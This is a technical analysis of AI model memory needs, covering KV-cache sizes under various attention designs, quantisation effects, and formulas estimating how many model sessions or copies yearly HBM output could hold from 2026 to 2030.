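Each attention layer contains many heads, which run in parallel and learn to pick up different relationships between tokens. In the original design, multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values. Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model from Meta, has 40 layers of 40 heads, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token. Singh calculates that this takes 0.82 MB per token at 16 bits per number.

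*Grouped-query attention* lets several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads in each layer but only 8 sets, so its cache takes 328 KB per token instead of 2.6 MB. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B uses the same method. Its weights take about 64 GB at 16 bits, and a session with 8,000 tokens needs about 2 GB of cache, according to *FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026). That is about 250 KB per token, or 32 GB at 128,000 tokens. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 GB of HBM, so it can hold the weights and eight sessions of 8,000 tokens.

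Qwen3-32B has about 3% as many weights as Kimi K2.6, yet its cache per token is seven times larger. A factor of two comes from storing Qwen's cached numbers at 16 bits instead of 8. The rest comes from Kimi's *multi-head latent attention*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. It compresses all of a token's keys and values in a layer into one short list of numbers, called a latent vector. The model learns how to do this compression during training. Kimi's 64 heads would otherwise need 16,384 numbers per token in each layer. The latent vector has 512, and another 64 record the token's position.

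Epoch AI estimates that latent attention takes three to four times as many attention operations per output token as ordinary multi-head attention, but reads much less from memory. *KV-LTM* notes that a server loses the memory saving if it stores the expanded keys and values instead of the latent vector. For Kimi K2.6, the cache would then be about 1 MB per token, even at 8 bits.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines latent attention with a second technique. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FlashOffloading*, calculate its cache at 16 bits as

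(78 layers × 576 + 21 layers × 128) × 2 bytes = 95,232 bytes per token.

A session with 128,000 tokens therefore needs 12.2 GB, and one with a million tokens needs nearly 100 GB. The 21 × 128 term is an index for sparse attention. Before each step, a small component of the model uses the index to choose the 2,048 earlier tokens that matter most, and the processor applies attention only to those. Sparse attention greatly reduces the reading and arithmetic for long contexts, but it does not reduce storage, because the next step may choose different tokens. The index in fact makes the cache 6% larger. (It does make it easier to keep most of the cache in ordinary memory.)

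With all values stored at 16 bits, Kimi K2.6 needs 70 KB per token, GLM-5.2 needs 95 KB and Qwen3-32B needs 250 KB. A model's weight count is therefore a poor guide to how much memory its sessions need.

### Layers with a fixed-size memory

In a more recent design, the cache does not grow at all in most layers. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 93 layers, of which 69 use linear attention and 24 use latent attention, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that a linear attention layer keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it as it reads, instead of comparing each new token with every earlier one.

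K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as K2.6, but its cache grows more slowly. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates the cache at about 26 GB for a million tokens at 16 bits. The estimate assumes a latent vector of 512 numbers and a fixed memory of 128 × 128 numbers for each of 96 heads. Those assumptions look sound because SemiAnalysis lists a latent size of 512 and 96 heads with a dimension of 128.

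The paper compares the 26 GB with about 2.8 TB for a conventional design of the same depth and width. That is a very weak baseline, because Moonshot AI already used latent attention in K2. With latent attention in all 93 layers, K3 would need about 100 GB for a million tokens, so linear attention cuts the cache to about a quarter of that size.

On the paper's assumptions, the fixed memory takes up about 0.2 GB per session, however little text there is, and is larger than the growing part of the cache in sessions shorter than roughly 8,000 tokens. *Minima-KV* (2026) makes a similar point about Qwen3.6-27B. Only 16 of its 64 layers keep a growing cache, which takes up 65,536 bytes per token at 16 bits, about a quarter as much as Qwen3-32B's, but each session also needs a separate fixed memory that compressing the cache does not shrink.

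The fixed-size memory also makes caches harder to share. An ordinary cache has separate entries for each token, so a server can reuse the entries up to the point where two texts diverge. A fixed-size memory blends everything the layer has read, so a server can reuse it only from points where it saved a copy. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the company contributed code to vLLM to handle this.

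It is hard to tell how much linear attention reduces K3's quality, because nobody outside Moonshot AI can compare K3 with an otherwise identical model that uses latent attention throughout. Moonshot AI reports that K3 performs worse overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol but better than the other models it tested. A severe loss of quality is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

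### What quantisation costs in quality

Rounding the weights to 4 bits is now routine for the largest open models. Moonshot AI applied the rounding during the later stages of K3's training so that the weights could adapt to it. Nvidia released *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4*, its own 4-bit version of K2.6, in May 2026.

*Kimi K2.6 2Bit GSQ*, from the ISTA-DASLab research group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, stores the expert weights at about 2.13 bits each and leaves attention and several other parts at 16 bits. This implies a total of about 300 GB, half the size of Moonshot AI's 4-bit version. The vLLM and Discoverer guides both use 4 bits, so that is a safer basis for estimating how operators run the model.

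For caches, Singh collects quality results from the papers that introduced each method and calculates how much memory each method would need for Llama 3 70B with 128,000 tokens of context. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so an increase means lower quality. LongBench is a set of tasks with long inputs.

| Method | Cache per session | Reported effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, every token kept | 41.9 GB | Reference |
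| 3 bits | 7.9 GB | Perplexity up by less than 0.1 |
| 2 bits, with recent tokens at full precision | 5.2 GB | Perplexity up by 0.03 to 0.3; LongBench about the same |
| Half of the tokens kept | 21.0 GB | 97 to 99% of task performance kept |
| A quarter of the tokens kept | 10.5 GB | 96 to 98% of LongBench performance kept |

Singh concludes that 8-bit caches lose no quality and 4-bit caches almost none, provided the software handles unusually large key values separately. Simple rounding to 2 bits raises perplexity by more than one point. SGLang's guide, however, warns of a small loss of accuracy at 8 bits and suggests turning the setting off if users notice it.

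These results are weaker evidence for Kimi K2.6 than they look. The methods treat keys and values differently because keys are harder to round, but a latent vector mixes the two. A latent vector is also compressed 28-fold, so rounding may have less redundancy to remove. Singh adds that the original papers used different benchmarks and mostly reported single runs without error margins. An 8-bit cache is a reasonable assumption for Kimi K2.6 because operators have published recipes for it. A 4-bit cache is plausible but less certain.

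### Dropping, compressing and sharing cached text

Deleting cached tokens is riskier than rounding them. A server usually keeps the tokens that earlier steps relied on most, but a later question may need one that was deleted. Singh finds that average scores hold up well after deletion, but models can abruptly fail tests that ask for one fact buried in a long text. Singh recommends keeping at least half of the tokens by default, and never deleting any when the task depends on retrieving facts.

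Wang, Wu and colleagues say that approximate methods for selecting part of the cache often reduce quality by at least 1%, and that this limits their use in live services. They have some reason to stress the loss because they are promoting an exact alternative, but the 96 to 99% scores in Singh's review show losses of the same size.

Learned compression could eventually do better. *Transformer-FSQ* (2026) trains a model to store its cache in a much more compact form. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B with 7,855 tokens of input, the cache shrank from 901 MB to 113 MB with eightfold compression and to 28 MB with 32-fold compression. The allocated memory matched the formula exactly. Kimi K2.6 has more than 1,600 times as many weights, and its cache is already far more compact, so the same factors may not apply.

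The simplest way to shrink a cache is to shorten the text. Moonshot AI tested K3 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. K3 scored 91.2 when the software condensed the earlier text once the context reached 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 when it had its full window of a million tokens with no condensing. Keeping more than three times as much text in memory did not help on this test, though it might on a task that depends on exact wording from early in the session.

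Sessions that begin with the same text can share one cached copy of it without losing quality. Singh gives an example of eight requests to Llama 3 70B, each with 128,000 tokens, of which the first 96,000 are identical. Their caches take up 335.5 GB if stored separately. Storing the shared opening once reduces this to 115.3 GB, a factor of 2.9. Few workloads share that much. The shared opening in *KV-LTM*'s example is a 500-token set of instructions, and sharing it saves little in a session of 100,000 tokens.

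Published cache hit rates do not measure this kind of sharing, because a hit often means that a session has reused its own earlier text at the next turn, which saves computation but no memory. Moonshot AI reports a hit rate above 90% for coding work on its service, and Wang, Xue and colleagues cite DeepSeek figures in which 342 billion of 608 billion daily input tokens (56%) came from the cache.

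Singh combines all these methods in one formula:

cache bytes = basic size × fraction of tokens kept × (1 + wasted share) ÷ sharing factor,

where the basic size already reflects any rounding. Using 2-bit numbers, half of the tokens and a sharing factor of 2.9, the cache would be 46 times smaller than at 16 bits. The bytes multiply neatly, but losses of quality might not, and Singh does not report a test of the full combination on one model.

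Shrinking the cache saves more memory than shrinking the weights once enough sessions share a replica. The 594 GB version of Kimi K2.6 needs about 1,040 GB to serve 100 sessions of 128,000 tokens each. Using the 2-bit weights would cut that total by 29%, and using a 4-bit cache would cut it by 22%. With 1,000 such sessions, the 2-bit weights would save only 6%, and the 4-bit cache would save 44%.

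### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their main models, so Epoch AI infers them from prices. Moonshot AI charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charged $30, or 7.5 times as much, for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its price as gross margin and that Moonshot AI sells K2.6 close to cost. It concludes that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than K2.6, and that GPT-5.4 mini, which costs about the same as K2.6, is probably smaller.

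Epoch AI does not estimate GPT-5.5's size, and its assumptions allow only a rough estimate. At a 50% margin, GPT-5.5 would cost $15 per million output tokens to serve, 3.75 times as much as K2.6. If cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, GPT-5.5 would have 3.75 trillion weights. It would have 1.9 trillion at a 75% margin and 5.6 trillion at a 25% margin.

Kimi K3's price and size are both public, so it can be used to check the method. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, also 3.75 times the price of K2.6, but has only 2.8 times as many weights. An estimate of its size from price alone would therefore have been about a third too high, assuming Moonshot AI takes a similar margin on both models.

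A deeper problem with the method is that a token's price depends mostly on how much computing it takes. In a mixture of experts, that depends on the weights each token uses, so a very large model can be cheap to run. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, lists 1.6 trillion weights for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with only 49 billion active per token. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, with 104 billion active. Prices also reflect serving speed, typical context length and competition, so they give little more than the order of magnitude of a model's size.

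A hypothetical model with 10 trillion weights, which is not an estimate of any company's model, shows how much model size matters. It would be 3.6 times the size of K3 and larger than any size the price calculation suggests for GPT-5.5. At half a byte per weight, it would take up 5 TB, or nearly 6 TB if scaling factors and unrounded parts add the same proportion as in K2.6.

We have to assume its cache size separately, because the number of weights does not determine it. With 120 layers of latent attention, 576 numbers per layer and an 8-bit cache, the model would need about 70 KB per token, twice as much as K2.6. If it used linear attention in most layers, as K3 does, it would need much less.

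| Model | Bits per weight / cached number | Weights | Cache per token | Session of 8,000 tokens | Session of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 / 8 | 500 GB | 35 KB | 0.28 GB | 4.5 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | – / 16 | – | 95 KB | 0.76 GB | 12.2 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 / 16 | 64 GB | 250 KB | 2 GB | 32 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 4 / 16 | 1,400 GB | 25 KB, plus 0.2 GB fixed | 0.4 GB | 3.4 GB |
| Hypothetical 10-trillion-weight model | 4 / 8 | 5,000 GB | 70 KB | 0.56 GB | 9 GB |

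With sessions of 128,000 tokens, the caches on one replica of Kimi K2.6 take up more memory than its weights once there are more than about 110 sessions. The hypothetical model reaches that point at about 560 sessions, roughly five times as many.

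## Calculation: how many copies each year's output could hold

The formula for the number of copies uses HBM output, the size of a model's weights and caches, and the number of sessions that share each set of weights. Its results range from a few hundred thousand copies to tens of billions, mostly depending on what counts as a copy and how much text each copy holds in context.

### The formula

Suppose the world has *M* bytes of HBM, and a share *u* of it is available for running models. Operators load *R* weight replicas of a model, and each replica serves *b* sessions. If the weights take up *W* bytes and each session's cache takes up *K* bytes, one replica and its sessions need *W* + *bK* bytes. The memory is full when

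*R* × (*W* + *bK*) = *uM*.

The number of sessions, *N*, is *R* × *b*. Replacing *R* with *N*/*b* and rearranging gives

*N* = *uM* ÷ (*K* + *W*/*b*).

The bottom line is the memory each session costs, which is its own cache plus its portion of the weights.

If every session has a replica to itself, *b* is 1 and the formula becomes *N* = *uM* ÷ (*K* + *W*). Weights then take up most of the memory. For a model the size of Kimi K2.6, with 500 GB of weights, a 128,000-token cache of 4.5 GB adds less than 1%, so context length hardly affects *N*.

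As more sessions share each replica, *W*/*b* shrinks towards zero and *N* approaches a maximum of *uM* ÷ *K*, so the size of the weights hardly matters. *N* reaches half of this maximum when *b* equals *W*/*K*, because the weights and the caches then take up equal amounts of memory. For the Kimi-sized model, that happens at about 1,800 sessions per replica with 8,000 tokens each, 110 with 128,000 tokens or 14 with a million tokens.

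In practice, *b* can't grow without limit, because all the sessions on a replica have to fit in the memory of one group of linked processors. If a group has *H* bytes of HBM and holds one replica, the remaining space fits (*H* − *W*) ÷ *K* sessions. Putting that into the formula gives

*N* = (*uM* ÷ *K*) × (1 − *W*/*H*).

The last factor is the share of the group's memory left after loading the weights. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, the successor to the GB200 version, has 20.7 TB of HBM. Kimi-sized weights take up 2.4% of that, and the 5 TB of weights in the hypothetical 10-trillion-weight model take up 24%.

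Many operators use much smaller groups of processors. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* describes running Kimi on four Nvidia B200s, which have 720 GB of usable memory between them. If the weights take 500 GB, the remaining 220 GB can hold 48 sessions of 128,000 tokens. If the replica takes 640 GB, as the vLLM and Discoverer guides indicate, the remaining 80 GB can hold only 17. An exabyte of HBM divided into such groups would hold 67 million sessions in the first case and 24 million in the second, compared with 217 million in full GB300 racks.

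Some services also load the weights twice. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, an engineering post by Umans AI, which hosts the model, describes a setup with two servers of eight B300 processors each, one for prefill and one for decode. If each processor has 288 GB of HBM, as in the GB300 rack, two copies of Kimi K3's weights take up about 60% of the total.

*K* in the formula is the average cache size over all sessions, and a few long sessions can dominate it. If 90% of sessions have 8,000 tokens and 10% have a million, the average is 107,200 tokens, and the long sessions take up 93% of the cache memory.

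### A worked example for 2027

Megaobzor's *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже* gives 2027 shipment plans for Samsung and SK Hynix. If the figures are in gigabits, they total 44 billion, which is 5.5 billion GB (5.5 EB).

With one session of 128,000 tokens on each Kimi-sized replica, and with all the memory available (*u* = 1), the number of copies is

5.5 billion GB ÷ (4.5 GB + 500 GB) = 10.9 million.

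For the other extreme, suppose all the memory goes into GB300 racks and each rack holds one replica and as many sessions as will fit. The sessions per rack are

(20,700 GB − 500 GB) ÷ 4.5 GB = 4,488.

The 5.5 EB would fill about 266,000 racks, which would hold 1.19 billion sessions. Without the weights, the count would be 1.22 billion, so the weights reduce it by only 2.4%. With the smaller GB200 racks, the total would be 1.18 billion.

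The same 5.5 EB would hold 1.1 million copies of the 10-trillion-weight model with one session each, or about 460 million sessions in full racks. The larger model needs twice as much cache per session, and its weights leave less room for cache in each rack.

With Micron included, the 6.9 EB planned for 2027 would hold 1.5 billion sessions of the Kimi-sized model.

All of these sessions are held in memory, but the throughput ceiling determines whether the processors could run 4,488 of them per rack at a useful speed.

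Because *N* is proportional to *M*, the results for a single exabyte can be scaled to any year's output:

| Model | Context (tokens) | Cache per session | Sessions per EB, one per replica | Sessions per EB, 100 per replica | Sessions per EB, full GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-sized | 8,000 | 0.28 GB | 2.0 million | 189 million | 3.5 billion |
| Kimi-sized | 128,000 | 4.5 GB | 2.0 million | 105 million | 217 million |
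| Kimi-sized | 1 million | 35 GB | 1.9 million | 25 million | 28 million |
| 10 trillion weights | 8,000 | 0.56 GB | 0.2 million | 20 million | 1.4 billion |
| 10 trillion weights | 128,000 | 9 GB | 0.2 million | 17 million | 84 million |
| 10 trillion weights | 1 million | 70 GB | 0.2 million | 8 million | 11 million |

### Output from 2026 to 2030

The next table applies the full-rack figures to the low, middle and high output paths. The results are upper limits because they assume that every byte made in a year goes to running sessions. They are calculated from the formula, and no company or analyst has published them.

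**Sessions that one year's HBM output could hold in full racks, in billions**

| Year and path | Output (EB) | Kimi-sized, 8,000 tokens | Kimi-sized, 128,000 | Kimi-sized, 1 million | 10 trillion weights, 8,000 tokens | 10 trillion, 128,000 | 10 trillion, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 low | 3.8 | 13 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 5.1 | 0.32 | 0.041 |
| 2026 middle | 4.1 | 14 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 5.6 | 0.35 | 0.044 |
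| 2026 high | 4.7 | 16 | 1.0 | 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.40 | 0.051 |
| 2027 low | 5.6 | 20 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 7.6 | 0.47 | 0.061 |
| 2027 middle | 6.4 | 22 | 1.4 | 0.18 | 8.7 | 0.54 | 0.069 |
| 2027 high | 7.5 | 26 | 1.6 | 0.21 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.081 |
| 2028 low | 6.2 | 22 | 1.3 | 0.17 | 8.4 | 0.52 | 0.067 |
| 2028 middle | 7.9 | 28 | 1.7 | 0.22 | 11 | 0.67 | 0.086 |
| 2028 high | 10.2 | 36 | 2.2 | 0.28 | 14 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
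| 2029 low | 6.8 | 24 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 9.2 | 0.57 | 0.074 |
| 2029 middle | 9.7 | 34 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 2029 high | 13.9 | 48 | 3.0 | 0.39 | 19 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| 2030 low | 7.5 | 26 | 1.6 | 0.21 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.081 |
| 2030 middle | 11.9 | 41 | 2.6 | 0.33 | 16 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 2030 high | 18.9 | 66 | 4.1 | 0.53 | 26 | 1.6 | 0.20 |

The million-token column describes a model of Kimi K2.6's size with a longer window.

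If each session had its own replica, the middle path would give 8 million copies of the Kimi-sized model in 2026 and 24 million in 2030. For the 10-trillion-weight model, it would give 0.8 million and 2.4 million.

The result varies at most fivefold with the year and path, but by a factor of about 320 with the model and context length. A forecast of HBM output is therefore little help in estimating the number of AI copies unless it comes with a model and a context length.

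*2028년 HBM 벌써 동났다?* (박, 2026), published in August 2026, reports that the brokerage Meritz Securities cited forecasts by Gartner and other research firms of about 55 billion gigabits of HBM in 2028. That is 6.9 EB, between the low and middle paths. Meritz also reported that four buyers had together asked for far more: 35 to 40 billion gigabits for Broadcom, 30 billion for Nvidia, 20 billion for Google and 10 billion for AMD. These requests total 11.9 to 12.5 EB, more than even the high path provides.

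The buyers' requests may count some memory twice. Broadcom makes AI chips for Google, as ZDNet Korea's *삼성·SK HBM, 올해도 잘 팔린다...양사 도합 300억Gb 달할 듯* (2026) notes, so Broadcom's request may include memory that Google also asked for. Without Google's 20 billion, the total falls to between 9.4 and 10 EB, slightly below the high path. The requests suggest that buyers would want the high path's output in 2028, but they don't show that the makers can produce that much.

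Less evidence is available for 2030. The South Korean government plans to double wafer production capacity over five years, according to Herald Business' *South Korea to lead global memory chip market through 2031* (2026). That is about 15% a year, between the growth rates of the low and middle paths. The plan covers all wafers, however, and HBM's share of them is rising. In 2025, SK Hynix forecast that the AI memory market would grow 30% a year to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix projects HBM market to be worth tens of billions*. This forecast measures sales in dollars, which would grow more slowly than bytes if prices fell. An analyst at the research firm Omdia expects HBM prices to fall in 2030 as fabs opening in 2028 and 2029 add supply, according to 황's *옴디아 "HBM 가격 2030년 하락 전환⋯신규 팹이 변수* (2026).

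### Memory already in service

One year's output only adds to the HBM in use. The memory in service at the end of a year is

last year's stock + this year's output − memory in chips retired this year.

No published source gives a retirement rate for AI chips. The closest evidence is the length of cloud contracts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis as saying that five-year contracts are typical. The next table assumes that chips stay in service for five calendar years, including the year their memory was made. For example, chips with memory made in 2024 leave service at the end of 2028.

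| End of year | Low (EB) | Middle (EB) | High (EB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| 2027 | 13.3 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| 2028 | 19.5 | 22.3 | 26.3 |
| 2029 | 24.9 | 30.6 | 38.8 |
| 2030 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 55.2 |

The stocks start from the 3.9 EB made in 2024 and 2025 and leave out earlier production, which was small. Micron put the 2023 market at about $4 billion, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. At $13 per gigabyte, that would be about 0.3 EB.

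On the middle path, the stock at the end of 2027 is 2.3 times that year's output, and the stock at the end of 2030 is 3.4 times that year's. With a three-year lifetime, the 2030 stock would be 29.5 EB instead of 40 EB.

Counting the chips sold gives a smaller starting stock than counting the memory produced. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks by the end of 2025. Together, they hold 0.8 EB. These racks make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so all the chips sold would hold 2 EB if the others had as much memory per unit of computing power. The production figures give about 3.2 EB, after subtracting the last eight weeks of output and the tenth of HBM that goes into other products.

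Part of the difference is real, because some older chips have more memory relative to their speed. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB and less than half the computing power of a GB200 processor, which has 186 GB. But production estimates may also be too high, or more HBM may be in warehouses than anyone reports. The true stock could be more than a third smaller than the production estimates.

Some of the stock is also in transit. Epoch AI's *FAQ* assumes that HBM goes into a processor about eight weeks before the processor is sold. Installing the processor in a data centre then takes another half a quarter to two quarters, according to the chip users documentation. Overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations by months in early 2025, but the cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks by late 2025.

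If manufacturing takes eight weeks and installation takes one quarter, about 40% of a year's output is not yet running when the year ends. On the middle path, 80% of the stock is therefore running at the end of 2026 and 88% at the end of 2030, when new chips make up a smaller part of the total. The share is lower at companies whose fleets are growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that it was 69% at Google and 74% at Meta at the end of 2025.

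The delay affects only the stock at a given date, not the number of sessions that a year's output can eventually hold.

### How much of the memory can serve sessions

The usable share, *u*, is the fraction of HBM that ends up in model-serving machines and that those machines can use for weights and caches. All five deductions below are rough.

*Products other than AI chips.* Epoch AI finds that AI chips consumed over 90% of HBM production in 2025. Keeping 0.90 is slightly cautious.

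*Unsold chips.* Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that about 700,000 H200s were in inventory at the start of 2026. At 141 GB each, they hold about 0.1 EB, or 4% of the HBM made in 2025, which leaves 0.96 of that year's output. The inventory was probably unusually large because US export rules restricted sales of the H200 to China.

*Advertising, recommendations and other products.* Meta owns roughly 10% of the world's AI computing power and uses about half of it to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Google owns about a fifth, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that other internal products use a little over a fifth of that. Together, these uses take up about 10% of the world's supply, leaving a fraction of 0.90. Other companies run recommendation systems too, so the true deduction is probably somewhat larger.

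*Training and research.* OpenAI spent half of its 2025 computing budget on research and development, and Anthropic spent more than half on research and training. Applying OpenAI's share to everyone leaves 0.50. This is the largest and least certain deduction, because no comparable figures exist for the thousands of smaller customers who rent AI chips. Some research also consists of running sessions, for example to test a new model.

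*System overhead.* Serving software leaves some memory free to avoid running out. A published command for running Kimi K2.6 with vLLM on eight B200 processors limits vLLM to 90% of their memory, so the usable fraction is 0.90.

Multiplying the five gives

*u* = 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.35.

Without the deduction for research, *u* would be 0.70. If research took only a quarter of the memory and each of the other deductions were half as large, it would be 0.63.

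The leading AI companies could hold fewer sessions, because they have only part of the world's computing power. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one Nvidia H100 processor. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. If half of that computing power went to research and the software left a tenth of the memory free, the five companies' services would use about 10% of the world's HBM.

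That share is probably rising. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. HBM output is growing by only about 65% over the same period.

The next table uses the middle path, *u* = 0.35 and sessions of 128,000 tokens. The stock figures also leave out memory still being installed.

**Sessions of 128,000 tokens in full racks after deductions, in billions**

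| Year | One year's output, Kimi-sized | One year's output, 10 trillion weights | Stock at end of year, Kimi-sized | Stock at end of year, 10 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 2027 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 2028 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| 2029 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 2.0 | 0.79 |
| 2030 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The stock columns better estimate how many sessions the world could hold at once, but they are calculated as if every chip were part of a modern rack. Many older chips are in smaller groups. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, which a single Kimi K2.6 replica would fill, leaving no room for sessions. This matters less by 2030, when most chips sold before 2026 would have left service.

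### Which assumptions matter most

Each assumption below is ranked by the ratio of the largest result to the smallest when only that assumption changes. The baseline is the 2030 output on the middle path, with a Kimi-sized model, 128,000 tokens, full racks and *u* = 0.35.

| Assumption | Range | Largest result ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | 8,000 to 1 million tokens | 125 |
| Sessions per replica | 1 to 4,488 | 109 |
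| Cache for 128,000 tokens | 3.4 GB (Kimi K3) to 32 GB (Qwen3-32B) | 9 |
| Usable share | 0.10 (five leading companies) to 0.63 | 6 |
| Memory counted | 2030 output alone, or all HBM running at the end of 2030 | 3 |
| Output path | Low to high, in 2030 | 2.5 |
| Weight size, with the same cache | 500 GB to 5 TB | 1.3 |

The size of the weights matters most if a copy means a complete, separate model. When each session has its own replica, lengthening the context from 8,000 to a million tokens reduces the number of Kimi-sized copies by only 7%, while increasing the weights from 500 GB to 5 TB reduces it tenfold. If a copy means a session, the length and design of the cache matter far more than the weights.

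Evidence suggests that typical context lengths are near the shorter end of the range, at least for single requests. Epoch AI cites a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The average request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. Coding agents averaged around 25,000 tokens of input, though their sessions can reach several hundred thousand. At 25,000 tokens, full racks would hold about five times as many sessions as at 128,000. However, these are averages over requests, and long sessions that send many requests may stay in memory longer than short ones.

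Caches may be larger in practice than a model's design suggests. Umans AI reports that about 3 TB of ordinary memory holds the caches for 24.8 million tokens of Kimi K3, or about 121 KB per token. The figure calculated from the model's design is 25 KB per token, plus a fixed 0.2 GB per session. The server may be saving several copies of the fixed part so that it can reuse a text from different points, and both reported numbers are rounded. Still, if the 10-trillion-weight model needed 121 KB per token instead of the assumed 70 KB, full racks would hold 42% fewer of its sessions.

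The amount of memory in each rack has little effect on how many sessions of a small model fit, but it matters for large models. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects the 8-layer stacks chip designers are considering for 2027 to cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte than 12-layer ones, because each stack still needs its own base die. If the shorter stacks cut a rack's memory by a third, to 13.8 TB, the same total HBM would hold 1% fewer sessions of the Kimi-sized model and 16% fewer of the 10-trillion-weight model.

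## Models of serving: when memory, bandwidth or arithmetic runs out first

A GB300 rack can hold 4,488 sessions of a Kimi-sized model, each with 128,000 tokens. But its processors also have to read a session's cache and do arithmetic for every new token. Published models of serving suggest that the racks sold by the end of 2025 could each keep only about 300 such sessions working at a speed users would accept, so arithmetic and bandwidth would run out long before memory. Memory runs out first if most sessions are idle at any moment, or if servers greatly reduce the work needed for each token.

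### Epoch AI's model of one rack

Epoch AI modeled the serving of Kimi K2.6, with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, on GB200 and GB300 racks, which use Nvidia's Blackwell processors. In each single-turn request, a user sends 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens and the model replies with 1,000. Each user must get at least 35 tokens per second, about the speed of Moonshot AI's own service for K2.6.

When a GB200 rack serves a batch of 100 sessions with 8,000 input tokens each, arithmetic limits prefill. Reading the 500 GB of weights once for the whole batch takes 0.9 milliseconds at full bandwidth, while the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per session, or about 100 milliseconds in total.

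Decode, by contrast, runs out of bandwidth first. To write 1,000 tokens, the processors read the weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds however many sessions share the batch. Reading the caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds per session, and the arithmetic takes no longer than that. *FengHuang* (2025) finds a similar contrast in Alibaba's Qwen3, where decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

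Servers can use the idle resource in each stage by running the prefill of some sessions while others decode, a technique engineers call chunked prefill. The whole batch then takes

time = max(1.5*B* ms, 869 ms + 0.5*B* ms),

where 1.5*B* is the total arithmetic and the other term is the total data movement. The two are equal at about 870 sessions. Below that number, each extra session shares the cost of reading the weights, so the rack's total output rises. Above it, the output stays at about 670,000 tokens per second, and extra sessions only slow each other down.

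With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack saturates at about 130 sessions, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input length. Epoch AI gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per session in one place but uses 0.5 in this calculation. The lower figure would raise the saturation point for 8,000 input tokens from 870 sessions to about 1,090.

The rack can run many more sessions than the 870 at which it saturates. At 870, each session gets about 770 tokens per second, 22 times the required minimum of 35. The maximum number of sessions is the rack's total output divided by 35.

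The case for large batches predates these racks. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* considers a model with 1.6 trillion weights on 20 H100s. With a single user, each token takes about 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic and 27 milliseconds of reading weights, so the processors are computing about 0.2% of the time.

Real servers fall short of their specifications, so Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 published test runs of K2.6's predecessor, Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, processors reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, and each step has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. These corrections lower the estimate for a GB200 rack with 8,000-token inputs from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

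The 30% also covers the time processors spend sending data to each other, which the model does not treat separately. It is therefore a fitted number and could differ for another AI model or arrangement of processors. The largest Kimi test runs used systems much smaller than a full rack. Before calibration, the model overestimated measured speeds fivefold on average, though by less in the runs with the highest output.

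### Can a rack read its memory fast enough?

A simple test shows when memory could be the limit. Suppose weights and caches fill a rack's memory and every session is generating. If each step reads everything in memory and gives each session one token, a speed of *s* tokens per second requires *s* full reads per second. With capacity *C* and bandwidth *W*, that is possible only if

*C* ≤ *W* ÷ *s*.

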